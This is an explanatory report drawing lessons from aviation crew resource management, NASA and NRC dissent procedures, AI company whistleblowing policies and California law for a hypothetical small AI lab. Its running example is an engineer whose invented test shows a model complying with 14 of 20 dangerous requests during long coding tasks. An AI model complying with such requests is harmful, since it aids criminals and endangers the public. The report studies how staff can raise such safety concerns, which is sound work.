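United began the first comprehensive American CRM programme in 1981, two years after a NASA workshop on the causes of air crashes. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm recount in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that the programme borrowed heavily from corporate management courses. Trainees diagnosed their own management styles, and many early courses included games such as deciding what to take when lost on the Moon. Some pilots called the training "charm school". Later courses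 dealt with actual flying, including how to brief a crew and catch an error early, and many crews practised in full flight simulators.

Junior crew learn to raise a concern in steps, each more forceful than the last. In the 1990s Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed four steps under the acronym PACE: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The table applies a version of these steps to Flight 173 and to the example lab. The fuel figures come from the accident report, but the spoken lines and the engineer's test result are invented.

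| Step | Flight 173, to the captain | The example lab, to a founder |
|---|---|---|
| State the fact | "We have 5,000 pounds of fuel and we're burning 220 a minute." | "The model complied with 14 of 20 dangerous requests in the middle of a long coding task." |
| Say what follows from it | "That's under 23 minutes. If we wait another 15, we'll have less than eight." | "Customers will run long coding tasks from the first day, so somebody will find this soon." |
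| Ask for a specific decision | "I'm not comfortable waiting. Turn towards the airport now." | "I don't think we should release on Friday. Give me until Wednesday to repeat the test and try a fix." |
| Act | "I have control. I'm turning towards the airport." | "I can't approve this release, and I'm asking the board to look at it before Friday." |

The speaker stops as soon as a step works. Most concerns should be resolved at the first or second step, for example when the captain agrees and turns the plane around.

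The crew of Flight 173 never got much past the first line. They gave the captain a fact, "five thousand," but left him to do the arithmetic while he was thinking about the landing gear. The holding pattern took the plane up to about 20 nautical miles from the airport, or seven minutes away at the speed it was flying. If the crew had used the second line, the captain would have heard that his plan left almost no margin.

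The third line is probably the hardest to say, because the speaker openly disagrees with the boss. It also makes the concern harder to misunderstand, because the founder has to say yes or no to a request for five more days. If the speaker says only "the model does odd things in long tasks", the founder can answer "interesting, keep an eye on it", and both people leave thinking the other agreed.

The two columns differ on the last line because a first officer has a second set of controls and can fly the plane. Many airlines also teach that if a pilot fails to respond to two challenges, the other should assume that pilot is incapacitated and take over. The engineer has no equivalent controls. She can withhold her approval only if the lab requires that approval, and the founders hold two of the three board seats.

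The script may also help with the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson identified. An employee who thinks she needs a solution before she speaks can see that the first two lines don't include one. But the script won't help someone who correctly expects the founder to hold the warning against her, because it makes her opposition clearer.

### What CRM training changes

In *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) combined sixteen evaluations of crew resource management (CRM) training. They found that participants rated the training about 4 out of 5, and that it had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge.

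The change in attitudes may not last. Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first course and found that acceptance of its basic ideas had declined, even where pilots had taken refresher courses. A small group at every airline had rejected the ideas from the start, and extra training did little to change their views. An airline with a thousand captains can tolerate a few such captains and pair them with strong first officers. The example lab has only two founders, so if one rejects the training, half of its leadership has rejected it.

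Behaviour is harder to measure, because a crew that works well together in front of an examiner may not do so on a routine flight. Helmreich and colleagues therefore preferred to send observers on normal flights, where the crew's licences were not at stake. Such observations showed that crews behaved better after CRM training if it included simulator practice and refreshers.

Even so, many trained people keep quiet. In *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012), 1,751 airline crew members reported staying silent in half the situations where they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often, and captains least often. Crew members' main reasons for staying silent were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressures such as time. Office workers without such training gave the first two reasons in Milliken's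 interviews.

The survey relies on memory, and people may remember the times they regret staying silent better than the times they spoke up without thinking about it. It also can't show how often the same people would have stayed silent without training. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a course solves the problem, since they come after three decades of effort in an industry where people who stay silent can die as a result.

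### Whether CRM training prevents crashes

Nobody has shown convincingly that crew resource management (CRM) training reduces crashes, mostly because crashes are rare. Suppose an airline would average two fatal accidents per decade without the training and one with it. Its chance of having none in a given decade would be 14 per cent without the training and 37 per cent with it. A decade without a fatal accident is therefore only modest evidence that the training works, and a single crash doesn't prove that it failed. Helmreich and colleagues thought that accident rates could never settle the question.

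In *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) examined 238 serious accidents involving US Navy helicopters and tactical jets between 1997 and 2007. About 69 per cent involved at least one failure of crew coordination. Aviators liked the crew resource management training and mostly agreed with its ideas, but the accident rate did not change significantly over the period.

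This result is only weak evidence against CRM. The Navy introduced CRM in the late 1980s and requires every aviator to take it, so the study had no untrained group and no data from before the training began. One would expect a steady rate both if CRM was already preventing many accidents by 1997 and kept preventing the same number each year, and if it had never prevented any.

Recordings from crashes suggest that getting people to speak is only part of the problem. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone on the crew had raised a hazard in all but two of them, one of which was the bombing of Air India 182.

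Noort and colleagues counted any mention of a possible danger, including remarks about birds near the runway. Their sample included Flight 173, whose crew mentioned the fuel problem but didn't get the captain to act on it. Flights on which a warning worked are mostly missing, because they landed safely and nobody published a transcript. The figure therefore doesn't contradict Bienefeld and Grote, who asked about whole careers, in which few episodes can have been as desperate as the last minutes before a crash. People may speak up when they think they are about to die but stay silent about smaller concerns.

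How crews responded to the warnings is more useful for a founder. In 33 of the accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns. Crews listened less well to junior members than to captains, and juniors raised fewer concerns when others listened poorly. Listening improved after about 1981, when crew resource management (CRM) began to spread. Crews also raised hazards less often, perhaps because they no longer had to repeat themselves. But airlines changed in many other ways over those years, and listening improved only at airlines from countries with low power distance.

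### Korean Air and national culture

Korean Air is the best-known example of an airline that supposedly fixed its safety record by changing how its crews talked. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that deference had made its first officers hint at dangers instead of stating them. In his account, the airline recovered after it hired an outsider from Delta Air Lines, who required crews to work in English, which freed them from the markers of rank built into Korean.

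Korean Air had several fatal crashes in the 1990s. In December 1999, one of its cargo planes crashed just after leaving London Stansted because the captain was following a faulty instrument. An alarm sounded, and the flight engineer called out that the plane was banking. The first officer, whose instrument worked, said nothing and did not take over. British investigators recommended that Korean Air adapt its imported training to Korean culture. In 2000, the airline put a former Delta executive, David Greenberg, in charge of flight operations and brought in outside trainers. It had no fatal accidents in the next two decades.

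Gladwell's main example, the 1997 crash of Flight 801 in Guam, fits his story less well. The plane hit a hill, killing 228 people. A few seconds before impact, the first officer said plainly that they should abandon the landing, and the captain agreed, but it was too late. American investigators blamed the captain's poor briefing and flying, and the failure of the other two men in the cockpit to monitor him. They also cited his fatigue, the airline's training, and the FAA's decision to restrict a system that would have warned controllers the plane was too low.

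Korean Air changed its management, its training and much else at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from franker conversation, let alone from speaking English. Even a long run without a crash is limited evidence for any single cause, as the arithmetic above suggests.

In research on national culture, Helmreich and colleagues found that American courses in crew resource management (CRM) worked poorly abroad. Junior crew could ignore advice to be assertive in countries where people consider it disrespectful to question a leader. But the researchers also thought that some of these countries, such as those in much of Latin America, might accept CRM more readily as a set of required behaviours, because people there prefer clear rules. They put Korea among the countries with this preference. When junior crew are required to call out a deviation from the flight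 path, they are obeying an order by speaking up.

Noort and colleagues found that a 50-point rise in a country's power distance score made junior crew about 1.5 times less likely to raise a hazard. They did not find that captains from high-scoring countries listened less well. The scores are for the country where the airline is registered, which may not be where the pilots are from.

A required call-out is useful at the example lab whatever anyone's nationality. If the founders require whoever ran the tests to report the worst result at every release meeting, the engineer no longer has to choose whether to spoil the mood, and her colleagues can't easily call her a troublemaker for doing her job. But the report could become a ritual. Helmreich and colleagues worried that crews who followed CRM as a procedure would forget that its purpose was to catch errors.

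### Operating theatres

Surgery has a hierarchy much like the one airline cockpits used to have. In *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (2000), Bryan Sexton, Eric Thomas and Robert Helmreich reported that 94 per cent of airline cockpit crew, but only 55 per cent of consultant surgeons, rejected the idea that junior team members should not question senior ones.

The most encouraging evidence that team training saves lives comes from US veterans' hospitals. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had introduced such training with 34 that had not yet. Surgical staff prepared for about two months, spent a day learning to challenge one another and to hold briefings with checklists, then had a year of telephone coaching. Deaths fell by 18 per cent at the trained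 hospitals and by 7 per cent at the others.

| | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Trained hospitals | 17 | 14 |
| Hospitals not yet trained | 15 | 14 |

Both groups ended at the same rate, and the trained hospitals improved more because they started at a worse one. Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training. If some of the trained hospitals had an unusually bad year before it began, they would probably have improved without it.

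Two other findings make this less likely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers compared similar hospitals, the decline in deaths was still about 50 per cent greater at the trained ones, and deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme. The training probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the benefit came from juniors challenging surgeons, since a checklist that reminds everyone to give antibiotics could save lives even if no junior spoke up.

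Reviews of the wider evidence give less reason to think that training helps patients. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, found large effects on the knowledge and behaviour of acute care staff, a small effect on their attitudes, and too little evidence to draw conclusions about patient outcomes. Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe (2020) reviewed fourteen attempts to improve speaking up or psychological safety in healthcare and found that only some worked.

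One of the better-designed tests of a short course on speaking up found no benefit. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop either before or after a simulated operation in which other staff did things that deserved a challenge. Those who had just taken the workshop challenged them no better than those who had not. A one-hour session on speaking up, arranged by a founder, would probably have a similar result.

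A boss's behaviour on the day can have a much larger effect. *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged the others, then gave an instruction that was plainly a mistake. It was challenged by 82 per cent of the encouraged students and 30 per cent of the discouraged ones. The students had only just met the surgeon, and no real patient was at risk. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. Still, the result agrees with the cockpit transcripts and with the note that seemed to make powerful leaders more open in Tost and colleagues' hiring experiment, and it suggests training the founders first.

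### Appointing someone to disagree

Some organizations try to avoid the problem by giving one person the job of objecting. This devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred choice regardless of their own opinion, so nobody should take offence.

Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a personal injury case. In some groups, one member sincerely disagreed with the rest. In others, one member played devil's advocate, and the researchers varied what the group knew about that person's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the latter knew that the advocate believed what he or she was arguing.

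In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. People may treat a role-player's objections as an exercise and then feel that they have considered the opposing view. At the example lab, a founder who appoints someone to attack the release plan could leave the meeting more confident in it.

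These were small experiments on decisions that didn't affect the participants. A devil's advocate also looks better when the alternative is no dissent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that followed an expert's recommendation. So founders should look hard for someone with a real doubt, and use a devil's advocate only if they can't find one. Asking a colleague to invent objections would waste time if an engineer had already seen the model fail.

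In the required call-out at release meetings, the tester should therefore say what she found and what she herself thinks of the release. If she has to give a reason against every release, she becomes a devil's advocate, and colleagues will soon learn to ignore her.

### What a small AI lab could copy

Nobody appears to have tested CRM in an AI lab, but the script should transfer reasonably well. The engineer at the lab also has three days to use it, whereas the KLM flight engineer had only thirteen seconds after the captain's answer. She can try the script's first two lines on Tuesday, repeat the test overnight, and ask for a delay on Wednesday with better evidence.

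The greatest difficulty in applying this training to AI labs is that pilots agree on what counts as danger, while a founder and his staff may not. No captain thinks that running out of fuel is fine, or that the first officer worries about it because of his politics. A founder can accept that the model complied with 14 of 20 requests and still deny that it matters, perhaps because the same information is available online or because a determined criminal would get it anyway. He may be right. The main argument in a lab is therefore likely to start at the second line of the script, which is simple arithmetic in a cockpit.

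The lab can have some of that argument earlier, when there is less pressure, just as airlines set fuel reserves before a flight. The founders could agree a month before a release to postpone it if the model complies with more than two of 20 dangerous requests in any realistic setting. The engineer's second line then becomes "that's seven times the limit we set", and the founder has to explain why he is breaking his own rule. This works only for dangers someone anticipated, and the long coding task may not have been one of them.

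Captains also have a strong personal reason to listen, because they will be on the plane. If the example lab's model helps a criminal, the founders will probably be nowhere near the victims, and postponing the release loses them money on paper. Better communication can help when a captain dismisses a sound warning about fuel, because the captain has usually misunderstood it, but it may not help with a founder who understands the engineer's warning and releases the model anyway.

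Finally, pilots can't opt out. American airlines must provide CRM training, and pilots have to keep passing checks to go on flying. At a small AI lab, the founders decide whether there is any training, whether they attend it, and whether to repeat it the next year, once enthusiasm has faded. Those who most need the practice are probably less likely than others to arrange it. If they are willing, they could spend an afternoon every few months rehearsing a release meeting in which one employee knows about a fault and has to raise it. The founders would practise asking what the employee found before saying what they think, and then telling the employee what they will do about it.

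## Reporting systems and formal routes for dissent

Even a well-trained employee can fail to get a concern addressed if the founder won't listen. Some industries have therefore set up formal ways to take a concern to someone else or to make the person in charge answer it in writing.

Three American systems have run long enough to learn from. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots and others who work in aviation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, lets its own staff file a "differing professional opinion". NASA engineers can record a "dissenting opinion" under rules the agency wrote after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

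| | Who receives the report | What protects the sender | Who must answer | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA analysts | Removal of names, limited immunity | Nobody | Selected reports without names |
| NRC opinion | A programme manager, then a panel | A ban on retaliation | A senior manager | A summary, or the full file if the sender agrees |
| NASA dissent | The next managers up | The right to go higher | Those managers | Usually nothing |

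The NRC and NASA have formal dissent routes for their own staff, meaning written procedures that require a named person to record, review and answer a disagreement. ASRS is not a formal dissent route, because nobody has to reply to the person who submits a report.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In the autumn of 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

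The FAA wanted to collect such near misses, but pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore agreed to pay for a reporting system that NASA would run. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) dates the start of operations to 15 April 1976. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened.
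2. An analyst who knows that branch of aviation reads it and removes anything that could identify the sender. The sender gets back a dated slip as proof of having reported.
3. If the report points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organization that has the authority to fix it.
4. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

The slip can protect a pilot from punishment. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally, and has no other violation on record from the past five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and the FAA can still record the violation. Even so, a pilot who reports a mistake is often less likely to be punished than one who keeps quiet, whereas the engineer expects speaking up only to increase the risk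 of a penalty.

NASA usually receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. It sent 36 alerts that month and has sent about 8,150 since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports. A single report is therefore unlikely to change anything by itself, though NASA credits the reports with helping shape crew resource management and the rule against idle conversation in the cockpit at critical moments.

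These figures can't show how dangerous flying is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Pilots may report more than mechanics because they make more mistakes, or because they have more use for the immunity. The ACSF, a charter aviation safety foundation, runs a similar programme for 292 members. Its *2025 ASAP Mid-Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that their reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation offered several explanations, including better weather, safer flying and less willingness to report, but the count alone can't distinguish between them.

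ASRS has also covered the whole country since it began, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many crashes it has prevented. NASA accepts that this number cannot be known.

### Disagreeing with the nuclear regulator from inside

The NRC's procedure, which dates from 1980, covers decisions rather than incidents. An employee writes down the agency's position, why they think it is wrong and what harm could follow. A senior manager then appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the issue, and the employee can propose one of them. The panel interviews the employee and reports to the manager, who must explain the decision in writing. The employee can then appeal, normally to the agency's most senior staff official.

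The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs roughly 3,000 people, but in most years only a handful file a differing professional opinion. Staff can also object to a particular document before managers sign it, which is quicker and probably settles many disputes earlier.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a formal dissent with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2013. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that its equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The review panel and a senior manager disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but the NRC published the file, so outsiders can read both his argument and the agency's answer.

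An answer can also take too long to be useful. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected in the early 1990s to rules that let power companies keep damaged steam generator tubes in service. An independent committee didn't report on his objections until 2001. It found merit in some of them but didn't recommend abandoning the rules. In 2016, seven NRC engineers worried about an electrical fault in reactors petitioned their own agency as private citizens, which suggests they didn't think the internal routes were enough.

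The people who review the opinion know who submitted it, so the employee's only protection is the ban on retaliation, which staff don't fully trust. Renée Pedersen, who had managed the programme, drew on staff surveys and employees' accounts for a 2018 internal study of reprisal. Even at this agency, whose whole purpose is safety, some people who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it, and others feared that they would. As in the wider survey of federal employees, these are perceptions, not proven cases.

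### Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam struck its left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. They wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three requests for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a firm requirement for them but did not ask the engineers analysing the damage. When nobody claimed to have one, she ended the effort. Managers wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to get that evidence.

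Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers leading the analysis, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had felt too junior to challenge Ham. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Pictures might not have saved them, but the board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

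Under the rules NASA wrote afterwards, a project team member who disagrees with a decision can either object but still support it, or ask for a formal review. In a review, the objector and the decision-maker write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take them to the managers above. The dispute can go all the way to NASA's administrator. NASA also created "technical authorities" (senior engineers, safety officials and doctors whose funding does not come from the projects they oversee), to whom Rocha could have sent his email had they existed at the time.

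The reforms got a serious test in June 2006, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both put on record that NASA should not launch until it had redesigned some of the foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July. NASA promoted Scolese the following year, and O'Connor kept his post.

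A safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but people across NASA could see that two officials had said no and kept their careers. In 2009, managers delayed another launch for weeks while engineers argued about a valve that had cracked on an earlier flight. Both episodes are better evidence about open disagreement near the top than about dissent by an engineer several levels down. Someone like Rocha could still choose, without anyone knowing, to "support the decision anyway" because it was less frightening.

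### What a busy hotline means

Companies more often rely on hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls on firms to publish their policies, cites the study's main finding that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. A company one standard deviation above the average in reports faced about 7 per cent fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 per cent less to settle them.

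The hotline may well reduce lawsuits, because managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. But a company where bosses welcome bad news would probably have both more reports and fewer lawsuits even if the hotline did nothing. The researchers could not assign hotlines to companies at random or directly measure how bosses behaved. The study is much better evidence against the common mistake of treating a quiet hotline as a sign that all is well.

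A small lab can't learn much from how many reports its hotline gets. NAVEX, the hotline company that supplied the data, finds that a typical client gets about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, the example lab's thirteen employees would send about one report every five years.

### Waiting for a second report

Employees who would speak only if someone else did might use an information escrow. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012), mainly with sexual harassment in mind. A victim deposits an accusation with an intermediary, who releases it only if somebody else makes a matching one. Nobody has to be the first to accuse someone openly, and a person whose accusation is never matched has risked very little. The nonprofit Callisto later built such a system for American colleges.

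The escrow fails when only one person knows about a fault. When a few people know, each must be much more willing to report through the escrow than openly for it to match ordinary reporting. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting the fault openly.

| People who know | Chance that somebody reports openly | Willingness to use the escrow that gives the same chance of a release |
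|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Impossible |
| 2 | 36% | 60% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% |
| 13 | 95% | 31% |

Three people know about the example lab's fault, so an escrow would help only if it raised each person's chance of reporting it from 20 per cent to more than 49 per cent. It might, since depositing a report feels much safer than confronting the founders. But once the escrow released two reports, the founders would have only three suspects, and anyone they accused would have a two in three chance of being an author.

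An escrow also works better for harassment than for a software fault. A man who harasses one employee may harass another next year, so the first accusation can wait for a second, whereas the engineer has only until Friday. She could ask the intermediary to release her report on Thursday even if no one has matched it, but that would be an ordinary report with a short delay.

### What AI companies promise

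OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. That October it became the first leading AI company to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. The current version, from January 2026, is thirteen pages long, up from three.

OpenAI's new policy treats reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. An employee who reports misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of safety rules, should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and then decides whether the right people are making the decision at issue with enough information. The team can take no further action or refer the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI sets no deadline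 for this review and says it is not a formal investigation.

The engineer's test result would count as a safety concern. The review could help her if the people in charge of the release had never heard about it. If they knew and decided to go ahead, the compliance team could close the case without asking whether they were right. OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about safety in good faith. They can, but the NRC faces the same difficulty and still appoints a panel to examine the substance of the disagreement.

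OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns through normal discussion before they turn to compliance. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes employees who did roughly that, emailing concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. A formal route would have helped them more if it had required someone to reply.

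The AI Whistleblower Initiative reviewed both versions. In AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. It praised the new deadlines, although they apply only to misconduct. Its remaining criticisms are substantial:

- Employees have no stated way to appeal, or to go straight to the board's safety committee.
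- It is unclear how independent the compliance team is of OpenAI's lawyers and executives.
- There is no separate process for complaints about senior leaders.
- OpenAI does not commit to publishing how many reports it gets or what happens to them.

In its 2024 policy, OpenAI also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The main text of the 2026 policy does not include this ban, though OpenAI now promises that it cannot access the technical data that would reveal who used the hotline.

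In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that anonymous reports go through NAVEX to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Both are co-founders, so an employee whose complaint is about the founders' shared judgment has nobody independent to send it to under this policy. Anthropic did commit to monitor and review how well the policy works, which AIWI considers a first among leading AI companies. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic lists two other channels, one for emergencies and one for general safety suggestions.

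Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026. In answers to the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, Google DeepMind reported the firmest deadlines, with a final outcome within 90 days and a right to take the report higher or outside the company if it missed them. xAI set no deadlines and said reports could go to its lawyers, human resources staff, managers or public authorities. None of the companies listed an ombudsperson. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic just under 5 out of 10, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, but it came out before OpenAI revised its policy and Anthropic published its own.

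Independent people to receive concerns are also scarce in the companies' wider safety plans. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published plans in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. The scores cover only the published plans, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

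AIWI warns insiders to get legal advice before using any internal channel, because 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had reported internally first. This figure makes internal reporting seem riskier than it is, since about three quarters of the whistleblowers who won awards from the commission had also started internally, and an employer can't easily retaliate against someone it doesn't know has reported. It still gives the engineer a reason to keep a copy of what she sent and a record of when she sent it, within the limits of her contract.

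Staff could also raise concerns with outside evaluators. In late September 2026, AI companies promised at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and two co-authors point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers two days later. Koch leads AIWI and has long campaigned on this issue. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators are of little use as a route for concerns while staff are unsure what they may tell them.

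### Trying the designs on the example lab

An outside ombuds is a neutral person who listens in confidence, explains the options and, with permission, passes on a message. The example lab could hire one for a few hours a month. On Tuesday evening the engineer could find out whether her worry sounded serious and rehearse what to say, without anyone at the lab knowing. AIWI already runs a similar service, Third Opinion, through which insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

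An ombuds could not keep an employee anonymous for long if only three people know about the fault she reported. A founder could reduce this problem by having the ombuds ask staff before every release for the worst result anyone had found. Because the ombuds would ask every time, the question would not identify whoever had raised a concern. The ombuds would still have no power to delay a release, and would depend on the founders for the next contract.

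Suppose twenty labs of this size shared a reporting system, paying a neutral body to collect reports, remove names and send out alerts. If they reported as often as the charter aviation foundation's members, the body would get about twelve reports a month. The founders might then read that a model at an unnamed lab had complied with dangerous requests in the middle of long tasks. If they thought all twenty labs equally likely to be the source, their suspicion of the engineer would fall from 71 per cent to about 4 per cent. All twenty labs would also have a reason to test their own models.

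This is the best of the four designs for spreading lessons, but probably the worst for stopping an imminent release, because it takes time to check a report and disguise its source. It also can't offer immunity from a regulator, the main attraction of ASRS, because American AI engineers need no licence. Such immunity wouldn't ease an engineer's fear of her founders anyway. The labs would have to agree on how to keep trade secrets out of the reports, and how to warn one another about a weakness without teaching criminals to use it. If the same funder supported both the labs and the neutral body, staff might reasonably doubt that the body was neutral.

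A written dissent record would require almost no resources. Before each release, everyone who worked on the model would choose one of NASA's options, and the founders would have to answer each objection in writing. Like a required call-out, the record would spare the engineer from having to volunteer a complaint, and a colleague who shared her worry would see it in writing.

The record would also help if the lab later dismissed her, because her colleagues could judge the dismissal by her dated objection and the founders' polite answer rather than by rumour. But employees may tick "agree" to avoid trouble, and a founder who expects a lawsuit may discourage people from writing anything down. The larger weakness is that the founders would be reviewing objections to their own decision, since nobody at the example lab is above them. NASA's engineers can take a dispute to someone above the project.

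The lab could partly fix this by sending every unresolved objection to the funder's representative, who holds the third board seat and would have to reply in writing before the release. The representative could then do something milder than withdraw the money, such as ask the founders why they can't wait until Wednesday. If the co-founder also had trouble answering that, the co-founder and the representative could outvote the other founder.

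With her original numbers, the engineer sees a 5 per cent chance of changing the decision and would speak if she saw more than a 10 per cent chance. A reply from someone whose money the founders need could plausibly raise her estimate that far. The representative would need access to a technical adviser, and might share the founders' wish for a quick release. The founders would also have to agree to the arrangement before anyone had a concern to raise, because an employee who contacts the main funder under a routine procedure looks much less disloyal than one who does it on her own.

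## Whistleblower law and how far it reaches small AI labs

Every remedy described so far depends on the founders agreeing to it, but the law can bind them without their agreement. It can forbid them to retaliate against an employee who reports a problem, or require them to set up a channel for reports. It can also provide for employees to be paid for information. But lawmakers wrote most of these rules for people who report crimes, and the example lab would probably break no law by releasing its model on Friday.

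The table shows how the main laws would apply to the engineer as of early December 2026.

| Law | Does it reach a lab of fifteen? | Does it protect a report of a grave but legal danger? | Must the lab set up a channel? | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the lab trains a very large model | Yes, for some staff and some dangers | No | No |
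| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, in the EU | Rarely | No | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Yes | Yes, if the lab fails to respond properly | No | No |
| US securities rewards | Yes, if the lab breaks securities law | No | No | 10 to 30 per cent of large penalties |

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers employees in every industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies. The law forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a legal violation to a government agency, a colleague who can investigate it, or someone with authority over her, such as a founder.

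A whistleblower needs reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, but can be mistaken. *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* (Ettinger, 2025) describes a worker who accused his employer of violating the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than others for similar work. He was wrong, because the Act forbids only differences based on gender, race or ethnicity. A California appeal court ruled that a reasonable belief was enough.

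This doesn't help the engineer, who thinks the release is dangerous but not that it is illegal. She would be in a stronger position if the founders had told customers in writing that the model always refuses dangerous requests, since a false claim may break consumer protection law. Section 1102.5 therefore gives her a reason to present her safety concern as an accusation of lying, which the founders would probably take much worse.

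Some other states protect reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. In Illinois, an employee needs only a good faith belief that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). New York has a similar rule. Under these general laws, the engineer would be safer giving her warning in Chicago or New York than in San Francisco, where many more AI companies have their offices.

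### Who can use SB 53

California partly filled this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It protects employees who report some dangers even when no one has broken a law, but only if the company, the employee and the danger all qualify under the act.

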